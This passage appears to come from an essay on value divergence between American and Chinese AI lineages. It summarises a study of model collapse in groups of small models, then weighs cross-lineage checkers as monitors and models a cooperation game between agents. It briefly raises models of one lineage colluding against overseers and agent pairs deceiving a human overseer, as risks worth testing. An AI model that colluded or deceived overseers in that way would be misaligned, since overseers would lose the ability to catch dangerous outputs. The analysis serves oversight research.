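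The recent behaviour of the American and Chinese governments fits this reading. The American government still opposes global control, but it has agreed to a limit on military conduct and to talks with China. China insists on national authority over values but also asks for universal human control. A common specification of values would contradict both governments' stated positions, while shared limits and testing procedures would not.

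### Whether it is useful for models to differ

Some researchers worry more about models becoming too similar. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models that learned from one another's output. They tested whether one model trained on all the data would keep its knowledge longer than several models each trained on only part of it.

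The researchers began with identical copies of OPT-125m or GPT-2 and a fixed set of 800,000 tokens from Wikipedia. In a group of 16, each copy received a random sixteenth of the text. Each model trained on its share and wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled the group's output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models for the next round. Each model kept its weights from one round to the next. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured each group's average perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

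The single model was best at first because it had seen the most human text, but it deteriorated quickly. Its running average stayed ahead for only three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best in both families. The group of 16 started badly and improved as the rounds went on. With a larger version of OPT, the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16, because large single models collapsed more severely.

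Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between groups, but larger groups still gained the advantage in later rounds. More random sampling also had little effect on the best group size.

Hodel and West explain the result by *effective data quality*, which is the distance between the training data and the truth minus the distance between the model and the truth. Training helps when the data are clearly closer to the truth than the model is, and does harm when they are clearly further away. A model has little to learn from its own output, which is about as far from the truth as the model itself, but output from a model that learned different things can still correct the first model's mistakes.

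Each model in a larger group also trains on less synthetic text per round, so it should deteriorate less even if its neighbours are identical to it. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the results, but conclude from further tests that it can't explain all of them.

The experiment measures how well models predict Wikipedia, so it isn't evidence about values. The models also differ only because they received random parts of the same English text, a much smaller difference than the one between two societies. Most importantly, they exchange all their output in every round. Two ecosystems that exchanged nothing would be more like two separate copies of the single-model case, which did worst in the long run. The study therefore supports having different lineages that keep learning from each other, but not isolating them.

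From these results, Hodel and West argue that no single model is best for everyone and that several conceptions of beneficial AI can be legitimate. They compare AI with banking, where many similar banks can fail together, and recommend that regulators require more transparency, monitor how similar models are and encourage developers to build different ones. The same monitoring could show when lineages are becoming too alike or moving too far apart.

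Divergence could also improve oversight if a model from one lineage checks the work of another. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous answers get past both. If they come from the same lineage and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Models from one lineage might also find it easier to cooperate against their overseers, since each can predict what the others will do. But the checkers need to agree on what is dangerous while making different mistakes. If they disagree, each will mainly flag answers the other considers safe. A developer would therefore want a checker that has learned the same limits on conduct from different data.

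### When agents from different lineages must cooperate

The case against value divergence is strongest for agents, models that act for people over many steps. A Chinese exporter's agent may have to negotiate with an American importer's, and agents from both countries might have to respond to the same cyberattack or financial panic. If they weigh honesty, loyalty to their user and risk to outsiders differently, each may wrongly predict what the other will do.

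A standard game shows how a small difference could have a large effect. Two agents can share information about an attack or protect only their own systems. An agent that shares gains 4 if the other shares too and nothing if it doesn't, while an agent that protects only itself gains 3 either way. Sharing is the better choice only if the chance p that the other agent shares satisfies

4p > 3

so p must be above 75%. Two agents that each expect the other to share with a probability of 80% will cooperate. If a few generations of separate training reduce this to 70%, neither will, and both end up worse off. Their aims haven't changed, and neither is hostile. They have only become a little harder for each other to predict.

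Agents don't need the same values to avoid this. Traders with very different moral views cooperate because they know from their contracts what to expect from each other. A limit on conduct could do the same for agents, for example by forbidding them to lie about a shared emergency, and a process standard could require developers to test their agents with agents from other lineages before release. In the game, such a rule works if it brings p back above 75%, whatever each agent thinks of the other's values. If only one lineage still followed the rule after several rounds of local feedback, the rule would make things worse, because the agent that shares would gain nothing.

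The evidence for either side is limited. One experiment supports the argument that difference is useful, but it used small models that exchanged all their output, and it measured something unrelated to values. The argument about cooperation rests mainly on theory like that described above. To test it, researchers could give the same joint tasks to pairs of agents from one lineage and to mixed pairs, in more than one language, and repeat the tasks when developers release new versions. They should include tasks in which the agents could gain by deceiving a human overseer, because a pair that cooperates well on those is dangerous.
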